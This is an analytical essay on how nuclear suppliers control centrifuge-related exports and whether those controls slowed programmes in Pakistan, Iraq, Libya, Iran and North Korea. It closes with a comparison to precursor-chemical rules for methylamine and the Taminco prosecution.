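But these items still had to be especially designed or prepared for enrichment. The list now covered an inverter built for centrifuges, but not a similar one built for another industry. It mentioned strong steels, aluminium alloys and fibres to describe a rotor tube, but did not restrict the materials themselves.

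After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had bought dual-use goods that the guidelines did not cover and used them to make items on the trigger list. The NSG's own history, the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), describes this without naming Iraq.

The suppliers met again in The Hague in March 1991. A working group then met four times over nine months to draft controls on dual-use goods, and the NSG adopted them in 1992. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the group, later said that suppliers had known about the problem before Iraq, but that the war gave them the support they needed for an early agreement. The first dual-use list took effect on 1 January 1993 and had about 65 items, according to *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* by VERTIC, a London organisation that works on treaty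 verification.

The trigger list gives examples, and officials can extend it to similar equipment designed for nuclear use. A machine tool cannot be classified this way because it can make a centrifuge part or a car part equally well. The dual-use list therefore defines its items by technical performance, and the suppliers tried to limit it to goods that were both significant for a weapons programme and practical to control.

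### Why outer layers catch more innocent trade

Together the lists surround the centrifuge with layers of control:

| Layer | Examples | List | Who else buys the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete machines and plants | Gas centrifuges, enrichment plants | Trigger list | Enrichment companies |
| Special parts | Rotor tubes, bellows, end caps, specially made inverters | Trigger list | Almost nobody outside enrichment |
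| Special materials and general components | High-strength steel and aluminium, strong fibres, high-frequency inverters | Dual-use list | Aircraft makers and other manufacturers |
| Machine tools | Precision machines that shape metal | Dual-use list | Engineering firms of many kinds |

A government that cannot buy centrifuges could buy the parts and assemble them, so the parts are controlled too. It could also make the parts itself, so the controls extend to the metal and the tools to shape it. American controls on the machines that make chips follow the same reasoning. Each extension affects more lawful customers, because a good lathe has far more uses than a rotor tube.

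Suppose a secret programme places five orders a year in each layer, and licensing officers recognise 90% of such orders but wrongly refuse 2% of innocent ones. In an inner layer with 20 innocent orders a year, they would stop 4.5 dangerous orders on average and less than one innocent order. In an outer layer with 5,000 innocent orders, they would stop 4.5 dangerous orders and 100 innocent ones. These numbers are invented, but they show why equally competent officers make far more mistakes in the outer layers. If the officers were more lenient, they would refuse fewer innocent orders but miss more dangerous ones.

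Evans (2014), in *Revising export control lists*, explains that specific entries lead to fewer licence applications than broad ones and leave officials less to interpret. But governments must update specific entries as technology changes, and companies have more room to argue that their products fall outside them. A very precise entry can also show readers how to build the item, revealing some of what secrecy once protected. The NSG has a handbook to help officials interpret its lists, but it had not published the handbook when Evans wrote, and he suspects that governments valued some ambiguity in the public text.

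### One inverter, from order to refusal

A British manufacturer that receives a foreign order for high-frequency inverters today must first classify them. The UK Government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) has separate categories for nuclear equipment and electronics. An inverter made for centrifuges belongs in the nuclear category. One made for general industry belongs with electronics if its performance meets the published limits, and otherwise may not be on the list. Classification can take some judgement, because the lists rarely name products as companies do. Evans gives the example of infrared cameras, which the European list describes by their type of sensor and the wavelengths it detects.

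If the inverter is on the list, the manufacturer applies for a licence. Officials check that it has classified the product correctly and then decide whether to allow the sale. Under the NSG guidelines for dual-use goods, they should obtain a statement from the end user of how and where it will use the goods. The buyer must also give an assurance that it will not use them for a nuclear explosive or in nuclear work outside safeguards. A dishonest buyer can easily lie, but the statement still gives officials specific claims to check. For example, they would have reason to question a textile factory that orders far more inverters than it has machines.

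Evans expects governments to approve most applications. According to the NSG, few parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have been refused listed items, and almost all refusals have concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. Each government makes its own licensing decisions, because the NSG does not vote on them and its guidelines are not legally binding.

If Britain refuses the inverters, it sends a denial notice to the other suppliers. Another member that receives an order for the same goods must consult Britain before it approves the sale. Britain cannot veto the sale, but the buyer can no longer count on finding a supplier that has not heard of the refusal. This procedure dates from 1992. In 1978, Britain had to approach other suppliers separately. The procedure depends on notices circulating quickly, and members complained of delays in the early years, so the group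 moved to a computerised system.

The buyer might instead order a slightly weaker inverter that falls outside the list. In 2004 the NSG adopted a catch-all control, under which a government can require a licence for any item that is, or may be, intended for a nuclear weapons programme. An exporter who knows or suspects such a use therefore has to apply even if the product appears on no list. The control covers items that a list could not capture without covering most of industry. It is also the hardest control to enforce, because it relies on what the exporter suspects, and a careful buyer avoids raising suspicion.

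Customs officers make the last check at the border, where they compare the shipment with the licence. Evans points out that the system depends on being able to define the goods, know whom to keep them from and control their movement. The denial notice and the catch-all help most with knowing whom to keep the goods from, since a list that describes an inverter cannot identify the company that should not have one.

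Suppliers must also write every change into national law, which takes time. In 1978 Belgium, Japan and Switzerland told the IAEA that they did not yet have the laws to fully apply the rules on technology. Delays still occur, though on a smaller scale. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export regulations revised to reflect nuclear group changes*, one American rule adopted changes that the NSG had agreed in June 2019 and June 2022, so the 2019 changes took at least three years to enter American law.

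### What inspections add

Refusing an export takes effect before the buyer has the goods and doesn't require the buyer's cooperation. But it blocks only that sale. The buyer can look for another seller, and the government that refused may learn little about what happens next. Safeguards work after delivery and require the agreement of the buyer's government, but they can show what that government does with its uranium.

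Accounting is possible because enrichment moves uranium-235 without creating or destroying it. By Holdren's figures, a plant that makes a kilogram of 5% fuel takes in 11.75 kilograms of natural uranium, which contain about 82 grams of uranium-235. About 50 grams should end up in the fuel and 32 grams in the waste. If inspectors weigh and sample the natural uranium, fuel and waste and cannot account for some of the uranium-235, the operator has made a measurement error or taken material elsewhere. Samples also show whether the plant has enriched beyond the declared level.

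Inspectors can do these calculations only for uranium they know about. Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted safeguards, but it pursued its weapons programme in secret. In 1992, after France changed its position and decided to join the treaty, the NSG made full-scope safeguards a condition for new sales of trigger-list items to countries without nuclear weapons. The new rule gave buyers a reason to accept inspection of all their nuclear activities, but it did not help inspectors locate undeclared plants.

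Export records can help reveal secret centrifuge programs. Britain inferred from an attempt to buy inverters that Pakistan was building centrifuges, before Pakistan had a working machine. Since 1997 the IAEA has offered countries an additional agreement under which they report exports of trigger-list equipment, so inspectors can compare what a country has imported with what it has declared. A licensing system is therefore useful even when it approves a sale, because it leaves a record of who bought what.

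Inspectors track uranium, so they may have no reason to visit a workshop that uses machine tools and steel to make rotor tubes. The decision to grant or refuse an export licence is therefore often the only check on dual-use goods, even though these are the goods for which officials find it hardest to tell a dangerous buyer from an innocent one.

### Why these goods could be controlled

Several features of the technology made this system possible. The suppliers noted in 1984 that a uranium centrifuge differs from other centrifuges in having a rotating baffle inside and fixed tubes for feeding in and drawing off gas, so officials can recognise one from a description. Its rotor spins so fast that it must be very strong, light and precisely shaped. This limits the suitable materials and the firms that can work with them. Nearly everything that touches uranium hexafluoride must also resist corrosion,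 which narrows the choice of pipes and valves.

The number of machines in a plant and the amount of identical piping that connects them also help the controls work. The suppliers admitted in 1984 that some stationary parts were neither difficult to make nor made of unusual materials. They listed these parts anyway, noting that a large order could reveal the purpose even if a single part could not. British officials had treated thorium in much the same way in 1950.

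It was also easier for dozens of suppliers to agree on the same lists because a government that refuses to export a centrifuge gives up very little trade. Evans describes the economic effect of restricting most technology for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as marginal, because companies export much of it in small quantities, if at all. He says controls on the dual-use goods that matter for conventional weapons often have a significant effect on national economies. AI chips are much closer to those goods.

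## Whether the controls held back centrifuge programmes

A supplier loses little by refusing to export a centrifuge, so the nuclear controls could be worth having even if they only slowed a weapons programme by a few years. It is hard to show that they did. Blackford (2005), in *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network*, a study for the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, explains why the record is lopsided. Failures make headlines, but few people hear of the successes, which are mostly decisions by mid-level officials to turn down an order.

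Pakistan, Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea offer the best test of the controls, because each tried to build centrifuges that the main suppliers did not want it to have. Most of the early dates and figures below come from a 2004 account of the five programmes in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

| Country | Start | Supplied from abroad | Machines | Working plant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
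| Pakistan | Early 1970s | URENCO designs; equipment from European companies | Roughly 1,800 to 3,000 by 1992 | Within a few years | Tested weapons in 1998 |
| Iraq | Early 1980s | Designs and advice from German experts; parts and machine tools | 500 planned for 1996 | None | War and inspections ended it in 1991 |
| Libya | Early 1980s | 22 complete machines, parts for about 200 more, and an order for 10,000 | 22 | None | Gave up the programme in December 2003 |
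| Iran | 1985 | Designs in about 1987; some 2,000 components | About 19,000 by 2014 | Still under construction in early 2003 | Bombed in 2025 and 2026 |
| North Korea | Late 1990s, perhaps earlier | Designs and a few complete machines | About 2,000 in 2010, by its own account | By 2010 | Has nuclear weapons |

The number of machines for Pakistan is inferred by dividing its estimated capacity of 9,000 to 15,000 SWU a year by an assumed 5 SWU a year per machine. If many of its machines had a lower capacity than that, Pakistan had more machines than this figure.

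### What the five countries managed to buy

The controls did least to stop Pakistan. Khan already had URENCO's designs when suppliers began to worry about him, and no international list of dual-use goods existed until the 1990s. Britain restricted inverters, but the American government never pressed Pakistan hard. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls the American effort "half-hearted" and blames Cold War priorities.

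In a 1999 interview cited by Albright (2001) in *Preventing Illegal Exports*, Khan said that intermediaries charged commissions of 15% to 25% on top of the original price, which gives a rough idea of what the restrictions cost him. A government that wants a bomb will pay that much. But the figure covers only the goods he obtained, and he didn't say what he had failed to get.

Pressure on suppliers may even have helped push Pakistan towards centrifuges. The country had begun work on two routes to a bomb, uranium enrichment and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. The United States pressed other countries not to help with reprocessing, and Nuclear Engineering International suggests that Pakistan may have concentrated on enrichment as a result. If so, Pakistan substituted a route that was easier to hide.

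Iraq had money and willing sellers but still did not get a working plant. According to Albright, its engineers realised early that they could not make the parts of a modern Western centrifuge accurately enough. They decided to buy parts in Europe for 50 machines, along with the factory equipment to make more at home and materials for a few thousand machines. At least two experts from a German company that worked with URENCO gave them designs.

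Small companies found the money hard to resist. One German firm had seven employees and annual sales of about one million Deutschmarks in 1984. Over the next few years it sold Iraq about 40 million Deutschmarks' worth of machines, for missiles as well as centrifuges, and earned another 16 million in commissions. The business ended when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. International sanctions then blocked delivery of a machine for making advanced rotors, and inspectors dismantled the programme after the war.

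Iraq had hoped to be running 500 centrifuges of an early URENCO type by 1996. Each would have produced one or two SWU a year, so all 500 together would have needed at least five years to enrich enough uranium for even an efficient bomb.

Libya shows most clearly that a country can buy centrifuges without being able to use them. It became interested in enrichment in the early 1980s and had help from a European expert, but it told the IAEA that it never produced a working centrifuge. In 1997 it received 20 complete machines and most of the parts for another 200. In 2000 it received two of a newer model and ordered 10,000 more, which would have been enough to enrich uranium for several bombs a year. Parts began to arrive in December 2002. In January 2004, inspectors found the equipment still in its boxes.

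By then several governments had intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya. Blackford reports that many people credit the seizure with persuading the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, to reveal much more about his programme. American and British intelligence had already been investigating the programme.

Iran got further but took a long time. It began its centrifuge programme in 1985 and received designs about two years later. It spent until 1997 trying to get a centrifuge to run, and the next five years building and testing machines. The enrichment plant at Natanz was still under construction when inspectors first saw it in February 2003. Iran had acquired machine tools, special metals and about 2,000 components from abroad, many of them from Germany and Switzerland. As a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it was under IAEA safeguards throughout.

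Much less is public about North Korea. Khan reportedly admitted sending it designs, a small number of complete centrifuges and a list of the equipment needed to make thousands more. In 2002 American officials accused it of enriching uranium, but China still doubted in 2004 that it had an enrichment programme. North Korea ended the doubt in 2010, when it showed visiting American scientists a plant that its engineers said contained 2,000 centrifuges.

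### The Khan network

Khan supplied three of these programmes, in Iran, Libya and North Korea. After building Pakistan's plant, he sold what he had learned, with help from the contacts who had helped him buy centrifuge equipment. Pakistan confirmed this at the end of 2003, after months of denials. By then his network was offering Libya a complete enrichment plant, a workshop to make more machines, instruction manuals and training courses on several continents.

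The suppliers' controls were meant to stop this sort of sale, but the network got past them by using companies in Malaysia and South Africa. A precision-engineering company in Malaysia, which did not belong to the suppliers' groups, made centrifuge parts for the Libyan order, including those on the intercepted ship. Blackford concludes from this case that companies in newly industrialised countries could make advanced nuclear equipment once someone gave them the designs. A company in South Africa, which did belong, built equipment to feed gas through the Libyan plant. This case was in a way more worrying, because joining the group and adopting its lists had not been enough to prevent it.

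Blackford identifies six weaknesses in the system. Members applied the rules weakly and inconsistently, partly because each judged for itself whether a sale was risky. For example, the United States objected to Russia's work on an Iranian power reactor, but Russia disagreed. Not every country belonged to the system. Many developing countries did not consider it legitimate, because a club of suppliers was restricting goods that the treaty entitled developing countries to use peacefully. Nobody could enforce the rules against a government that ignored them. Suppliers had few ways to verify what happened to dual-use goods after delivery. Governments shared too little of the information that might have revealed a secret programme.

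He proposes that every country adopt the trigger list, that richer members help others apply it, and that suppliers report some dual-use exports to the IAEA. There is no treaty on nuclear exports, and he wants one in the long run.

Blackford still thinks the system is worth keeping. He argues that if the controls had not at least partly worked, Iran and Libya could have bought their equipment from established suppliers and would not have needed Khan. The traditional suppliers have not exported a complete enrichment or reprocessing plant since the 1970s. Albright likewise found that countries seeking weapons had little success buying whole plants in the two decades before 2001, and turned to parts, drawings and materials.

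The contrast between Israel's purchases and Libya's is good evidence that the controls changed what a country could buy. In the 1950s and 1960s France supplied Israel with both a reactor and a plutonium separation plant. Forty years later Libya had to buy from smugglers, and the boxes of parts it received were far less useful than a plant the seller had built and tested.

### Kemp's argument that the barrier has gone

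All five countries had foreign help, which suggests that they needed it. In a 2014 article, Kemp draws the opposite conclusion from a larger group of countries. He argues that nearly all states could now build a simple centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or any material that suppliers could withhold.

Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he and his colleagues had studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes, including some in countries that never sought a bomb, such as Italy and Sweden. They interviewed the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, and worked out what tools and skills a basic centrifuge requires. Kemp concluded that technology had been a real barrier in the 1950s but that this barrier slowly disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s.

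Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". Kemp thinks many or most developing countries could now match those resources. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, gives a slightly different count in his review of the article, *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*. He writes that thirteen of the twenty states that had built enrichment facilities did so without outside help, and that several others could have. States without outside help could still use the necessary information, which had long been public.

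Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) includes a passage from Kemp's article on how much smaller the task of enriching uranium had become. The wartime gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed 12,000 people at its peak and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could have built a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. Kemp thought it might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

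Kemp's best evidence about small teams comes from an American experiment. Around 1960 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, wanted to know how easily other countries could use centrifuges, so it asked a contractor, the Union Carbide Nuclear Company, to develop one from a simple Soviet design. According to Kemp's account, quoted by the National Security Archive, a team of no more than 15 people had learned to make every component itself and had run a cascade at 80% efficiency within 15 months.

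Union Carbide also estimated how long three kinds of country would take to produce highly enriched uranium. It revised its estimates in 1964:

| Type of country | Examples | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate | 1964 estimate, with knowledge of American work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate | Israel, Brazil | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
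| Non-industrial | Cuba, Egypt | 8 years, with help | Could not do it alone | 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

Kemp cites secret American and British studies to support his argument, and the 1960 report did conclude that a small hidden plant "would not be too difficult" to build. But the 1964 figures also give some support to the controls. Union Carbide estimated that keeping American work secret would delay an industrial country by three years and an intermediate country by two. It also expected intermediate countries to import some equipment, and it did not think non-industrial countries could succeed alone.

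Kemp can reply that this was sixty years ago. The centrifuge has stayed the same while industry has spread, so countries that were once too poor to build it can now do so. This point applies only partly to AI chips, which improve every year.

### Whether the importers needed their imports

Albright wrote in 2001 that few of the states seeking nuclear weapons had been able to "go it alone". He and Kemp appear to disagree because they counted different groups of countries. Albright looked at countries that wanted weapons, often in secret and against opposition. Kemp looked at countries that developed centrifuges. Many of these, including Sweden, had strong industries and faced no embargo.

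For chip controls, the important cases are the countries that suppliers were trying to stop. All five in the table imported, but a country may import because it is quicker rather than because it has to. Iraq's engineers doubted they could make a modern Western machine, but Kemp's claim is about a simpler one. The engineers may have made their task harder by choosing the better design. Foreign help may have encouraged such choices, since the experts willing to sell their help knew URENCO's machines.

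Kemp accepts that Libya, which failed even with help, is harder to fit into his argument. He told MIT News that Libya and possibly Iraq were held back by their own political and bureaucratic institutions, and that a country still has to know how to run a research programme. He adds that technology barriers make such weaknesses worse. A badly run programme may succeed if it can buy a finished machine, but probably will not if it has to solve every problem itself. Controls may therefore work best against the governments that most need foreign suppliers.

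Kemp does not propose abolishing the controls, partly because they also limit other ways of making bomb material. Jenkins calls them a hurdle that forces a country to develop its own centrifuge and spend time solving the problems that arise.

The Iranian programme gives some idea of how long a country may be delayed. In 1960 Union Carbide expected an intermediate country to take 6.5 years, and in 1964 it expected nine. Iran started in 1985 with far more published information, received designs and components, and still had no finished plant about 18 years later. If the estimates were right, something delayed it by nine years or more. The controls were probably part of the reason, but Iran was at war with Iraq until 1988, and nobody outside the programme knows how well its managers ran it or how urgently the government wanted results.

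### Alliances, sanctions and force

If Kemp is right that more than a dozen countries developed centrifuges by themselves, the small number of nuclear-armed states is weak evidence that the controls worked, because most of those countries could have built a bomb but chose not to. He thinks good relations with the United States and the absence of a serious threat explain most of this restraint. International disapproval of nuclear weapons also played a part.

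Jenkins gives more credit to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By his count, only nine states are known or suspected to have carried out secret nuclear work after joining it, and seven of them gave it up well short of a bomb. He suspects that members do not want an arms race with their neighbours, which would mean that export controls are not the reason they have no bomb.

Where governments did want the bomb, other pressures added to the controls. The sanctions that stopped Iraq's rotor machine were a response to its invasion of Kuwait, and without the war Iraq's programme would have continued. Libya gave up its programme after negotiating with Britain and the United States. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, by outside estimates. Pakistan, by contrast, faced less pressure because the United States valued it as an ally.

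*Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries*, by the Congressional Research Service, notes that India, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan all acquired enrichment or reprocessing technology either in secret or before the Nuclear Suppliers Group existed. This fits the view that the group ended open sales of this technology. But the group did not stop every determined buyer, since at least Iran, North Korea and Pakistan continued to obtain equipment after it was formed.

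### Iran since the strikes of 2025

In June 2025, after controls, inspections and negotiations had not stopped Iran's enrichment programme, Israel and the United States bombed the country's nuclear sites during a 12-day war. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes Iran's enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged, except for a new one at Isfahan that Iran had declared on 12 June. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started first. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained uranium.

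Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. By Holdren's figures, further enrichment would make that enough for about five simple bombs or ten more efficient ones. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* quotes Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, as saying in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that the stockpile had not moved from Isfahan, but no inspector has been able to check.

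A second war began on 28 February 2026 and damaged more nuclear facilities. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the United Nations Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station that month but no other site, according to Hürriyet Daily News (*UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). By mid-November the agency could not confirm that Iran had kept its declared uranium in peaceful use.

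Export controls can do little about uranium that Iran has already enriched, and nothing about what its engineers know. They could make it harder to replace thousands of broken centrifuges, but how much harder depends on how many parts Iran can now make itself. Because of the bombing, the IAEA also lost its access, which had been the best source of information about what Iran was doing.

### Lasers as a way round the centrifuge

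The lists describe particular equipment, so a country could try to avoid them by enriching uranium in some other way. Iraq did this in the 1980s. Alongside its centrifuges it ran a large secret programme that separated the isotopes with electromagnets, a method from the Manhattan Project that most governments considered obsolete. Inspectors discovered it only after the 1991 war.

The most discussed new method uses lasers, which can be tuned to affect one isotope and not the other. In 2009 GE Hitachi applied for an American licence to build a commercial plant using Silex, a process from the Australian company Silex Systems. GE Hitachi said the plant would be smaller and use less energy than a centrifuge plant. Both features would also make a secret plant harder to find.

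In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, James Acton, a physicist who studies nuclear policy, describes the problem this posed for regulators. They had to consider whether GE Hitachi could keep the details secret for decades if foreign governments repeatedly tried to get them, and whether any technical obstacle would stop someone from using the process to make bomb material. Even if the details stayed secret, other countries might develop laser enrichment independently. Refusing the licence was also risky, because Silex Systems might take the process to another country and the United States might be unable to prevent it.

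Secrecy did not reliably protect URENCO's technology. The Dutch government tightened security after Khan's theft, but German experts later passed know-how to Iraq in much the same way, and this was discovered only in the early 1990s.

The United States licensed GE Hitachi's laser enrichment plant in 2012, but the company never built it. The trigger list covers equipment especially designed for laser enrichment, but ordinary lasers and optical parts have many other buyers. If Kemp is right that most states can build a basic centrifuge, few of them have much reason to attempt laser enrichment, which large companies have found difficult. Lasers would matter more as a way round the controls if Kemp were wrong and the centrifuge controls still worked well.

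### Delay, warning or prevention

The evidence is strongest for delay, though nobody can say how many years the controls added. Iraq and Libya each spent about a decade or more without producing a working plant, and Iran took about 18 years to get close. All three had to assemble their programmes from parts because nobody would openly sell them a plant. Pakistan, which had the designs early and bought its equipment before most of the dual-use controls existed, was much faster.

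The value of a delay depends on what happens during it. Iraq was still years from a bomb when the 1991 war brought in inspectors. Libya had not unpacked its equipment when it agreed to surrender it. In Iran, the delay lasted long enough for an opposition group to expose Natanz in 2002, so negotiations began before the plant was running. But Blackford points out that Iran and Libya both came close to having large plants before the world found out, and he doubts that export controls will always delay a programme long enough for inspectors to do their work.

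Foreign purchases gave useful warning of some centrifuge programmes but not others. They alerted Britain to Pakistan's programme as early as 1976, though the United States did not make full use of the time this gained. Iraq's purchases led intelligence agencies to suspect a programme, but not to realise its scale. Iran bought equipment in Europe for years, and its programme stayed largely secret until 2002. Such warning also depends on the country needing foreign goods. A government that built simple machines at home, as Kemp describes, would place few suspicious orders.

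There is little evidence that export controls alone can stop a capable and determined government. Pakistan and North Korea built bombs despite the controls, and if Iran has been stopped, air strikes stopped it. The controls may have been decisive against Libya, whose engineers could not make a centrifuge and whose suppliers were smugglers. A terrorist group would have had no state laboratories and far less money than Libya, and nothing in Kemp's study suggests that such a group could build an enrichment plant.

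## How precursor chemicals are controlled, and the case of methylamine

Making methamphetamine takes far less engineering than enriching uranium, and factories buy the ingredients every day. Governments cannot ban those chemicals without closing the factories, so precursor rules let the trade continue but make sellers find out who their customers are, in the hope of exposing the few who want the chemicals for drugs.

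### The 1988 convention and its two tables

In December 1988 governments agreed on the United Nations Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances. Earlier treaties had mostly dealt with the drugs themselves, but this one also covered the chemicals used to make them, which it lists in two tables. *The International Drug Control Conventions* (2024), published by the United Nations, gives the tables as of December 2024. Table I includes acetic anhydride, which heroin makers use, and ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, two decongestants that methamphetamine makers use. Table II has eight entries, mostly bulk solvents and acids such as acetone and sulphuric acid.

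For chemicals in both tables, governments must monitor international trade, require proper labels and documents, and warn each other about suspicious shipments. For Table I chemicals, if the importing country has asked for advance notice, the exporting government must also tell it the seller, the buyer, the quantity, the expected point of entry and the expected date of dispatch before the goods leave. The importing government then has time to check the buyer and object. It is better placed to do this than the exporting government, because its officials can visit the buyer's premises much more easily.

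UNODC explains that either a government or the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), the UN body that monitors the treaty, can propose adding a chemical to the treaty's tables, and a commission of governments decides. Because the tables name particular molecules, a drug maker may be able to switch to a closely related chemical that isn't listed yet. The board's *Red List* (2025) shows governments trying to list such chemicals before drug makers use them. Of the 18 entries they added in December 2024, 16 were versions of two acids.

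Methylamine is in neither table. It may be on the INCB's surveillance list of chemicals outside the tables, but that would make little legal difference, since the INCB only asks governments and companies to be watchful about those chemicals. No UN rule requires a country exporting methylamine to notify anyone that a shipment is on its way, so the checks depend on the laws of the exporting and importing countries.

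Calcium chloride is also outside the tables, and national laws on it are uneven. According to Bloomberg's *Narcos Are Waging a New Drug War*, selling it in Ecuador or Colombia without a licence is illegal. A Texas company that sells it in Peru says it follows all laws there, although police have regularly seized its product.

Even the controls on Table I chemicals have gaps. A 2020 Bloomberg investigation found that Mexican drug makers had easily obtained acetic anhydride from the legal market, which American companies helped to supply. International authorities can stop sales between countries but not within them, and American law often did not apply to the companies' Mexican subsidiaries.

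On the convention's thirtieth anniversary, INCB (2019) reported overall improvements in preventing the diversion of chemicals in the two tables. The board helps run the system it is judging, and its claim does not cover methylamine.

### The American lists

The United States passed its own law, the Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act, in 1988. It required companies that handled listed chemicals to identify their customers, keep records, report suspicious orders and notify the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) of imports and exports. In 1993 Congress added a requirement to register with the DEA.

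Most of these duties apply only above a certain quantity. The threshold for methylamine is one kilogram, according to *Maintenance of records* (2026), a federal regulation on the eCFR website. Sales to the same customer within a calendar month count together toward the threshold. A DEA table updated in November 2025 gives the same figure for domestic sales, imports and exports. Thresholds for other chemicals range from one gram to well over a tonne, and some chemicals have none, so the duties apply to sales of any size.

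| Chemical | Drug feared | UN table | American list | American export threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudoephedrine | Methamphetamine | Table I | List I | None: every export counts |
| Methylamine | Methamphetamine | Neither | List I | 1 kg |
| Acetic anhydride | Heroin | Table I | List II | 1,023 kg |
| Acetone | Cocaine, heroin and others | Table II | List II | 1,500 kg |

The UN and American systems rank the chemicals differently. Acetic anhydride is in the stricter UN table but on the less strict American list, while methylamine is on the stricter American list and in no UN table. The nuclear suppliers, by contrast, spent years agreeing on common lists so that a buyer refused by one country could not order from another.

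Regulators also have to decide which products containing methylamine to control. Federal limits listed on CustomsMobile exempt mixtures that contain up to 20% methylamine by weight. But methylamine dissolved in water or another inert liquid does not count as a mixture, so it is controlled at any strength. Otherwise a seller could avoid the controls by adding water. Only the methylamine counts towards the threshold, so 2.5 kilograms of the usual 40% solution reaches it.

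### One legal sale, from maker to user

An American manufacturer that sells methylamine to a pesticide company in Mexico must first register with the DEA, and so must any contractor that pours the chemical into drums. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires manufacturers to report on what they produce.

The order is for 96 drums of 40% solution, which weigh about 16,800 kilograms and contain about 6,700 kilograms of methylamine. This is thousands of times the threshold, so the manufacturer must identify the customer. According to *United States of America v. Taminco US, Inc* (2015), a charge sheet from the U.S. Attorney's Office in eastern Pennsylvania, the seller must make a good-faith inquiry into whether a foreign customer exists and whether its business appears to be valid.

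The manufacturer then files an export declaration, normally at least 15 days before shipment. The DEA can suspend the export if it thinks someone may divert the chemical. The manufacturer must keep a record of the sale for two years, and Amin notes that the DEA routinely inspects such records. The manufacturer must also tell the DEA if the order looks suspicious or an unusual amount of the chemical goes missing on the way.

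Mexico's 2023 reform, the *Decreto por el que se reforman, adicionan y derogan diversas disposiciones*, allows precursors to enter the country only through customs posts that the health ministry has chosen, and never by mail or courier. The importer must record the transaction in a government database within 24 hours, keep copies of the other party's documents for five years, and show that the purchase fits its line of business.

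Finally, the pesticide company turns the methylamine into pesticide. American rules barely cover this last step because they are aimed at companies that make or trade in listed chemicals, which generally excludes companies that only consume them. Nobody compares what enters the factory with what leaves it, as IAEA inspectors do with uranium. Mexico's reform goes further by requiring companies to report their production orders and theoretical yield, the amount of product that a given quantity of chemical should make. Officials could use these figures to find companies that buy far more than they need.

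### What happened at Taminco

Taminco, a Pennsylvania company, was one of the world's largest producers of methylamine and had every registration it needed. Between October 2007 and June 2010 it sold 47 loads to customers in Mexico through a local agent. At the usual weight per load, this came to about 790 tonnes of solution. Taminco collected the customers' names and addresses from the agent but did not check whether the customers existed, whether their businesses were real, or why they wanted the chemical.

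Mexican officials stopped five of the loads at the border in March 2010. Two eventually crossed, but the other three, about 288 drums, left a warehouse on the American side in May, and Taminco never found out where they went. Taminco still resumed shipments to the same customer in June, and Mexico stopped about six more loads.

Mexico's refusal had kept three loads out of the country for a time, but neither Taminco nor anyone else told the DEA that drums were missing, so American officials did not know to look for them. American agents found the first trace in August 2011, more than a year later, when they discovered some drum wrappers in an empty house in Arizona. They eventually recovered eleven of the 288 drums.

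In November 2015 Taminco pleaded guilty to six counts of failing to identify customers and to report losses, involving about 100 tonnes of solution. It paid $860,374 in criminal penalties and $475,000 in a civil settlement covering 19 shipments, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Allentown Company Sentenced For Violating Procedures Related To Chemical Shipments*. Prosecutors did not accuse Taminco of knowingly supplying drug makers. The DEA let the company keep its registrations in return for a promise to follow stricter procedures.

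The case got little attention until December 2020, when Cam Simpson wrote about it in Bloomberg Businessweek. The chemistry blog Chemjobber (2020) quotes the opening of his article. One of the two customers in the criminal case may never have existed, and Taminco's sales agent controlled the other. Simpson reported that in the first half of 2010 the two bought enough methylamine to make nearly 100,000 kilograms of methamphetamine, more than ten times as much as American police seized in the whole year.

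Simpson argued that sellers have little to fear from the law. According to a summary in Chemical Processing's *Drug Laws Fail To Stop Flow Of Chemicals To Cartels* (2020), the Taminco case was probably the only prosecution of its kind in a decade. The penalties equaled about an hour and 13 minutes of sales for Eastman, which had bought Taminco in December 2014.

That comparison makes the penalty look smaller than it was, because Eastman did not own Taminco when the sales took place. Taminco charged about $35,000 a load, so the 19 shipments in the civil settlement brought in roughly $670,000, and the penalties were about twice that. A company that expected to be caught would not have taken the risk, but with perhaps one prosecution in ten years, few companies would expect to be caught.

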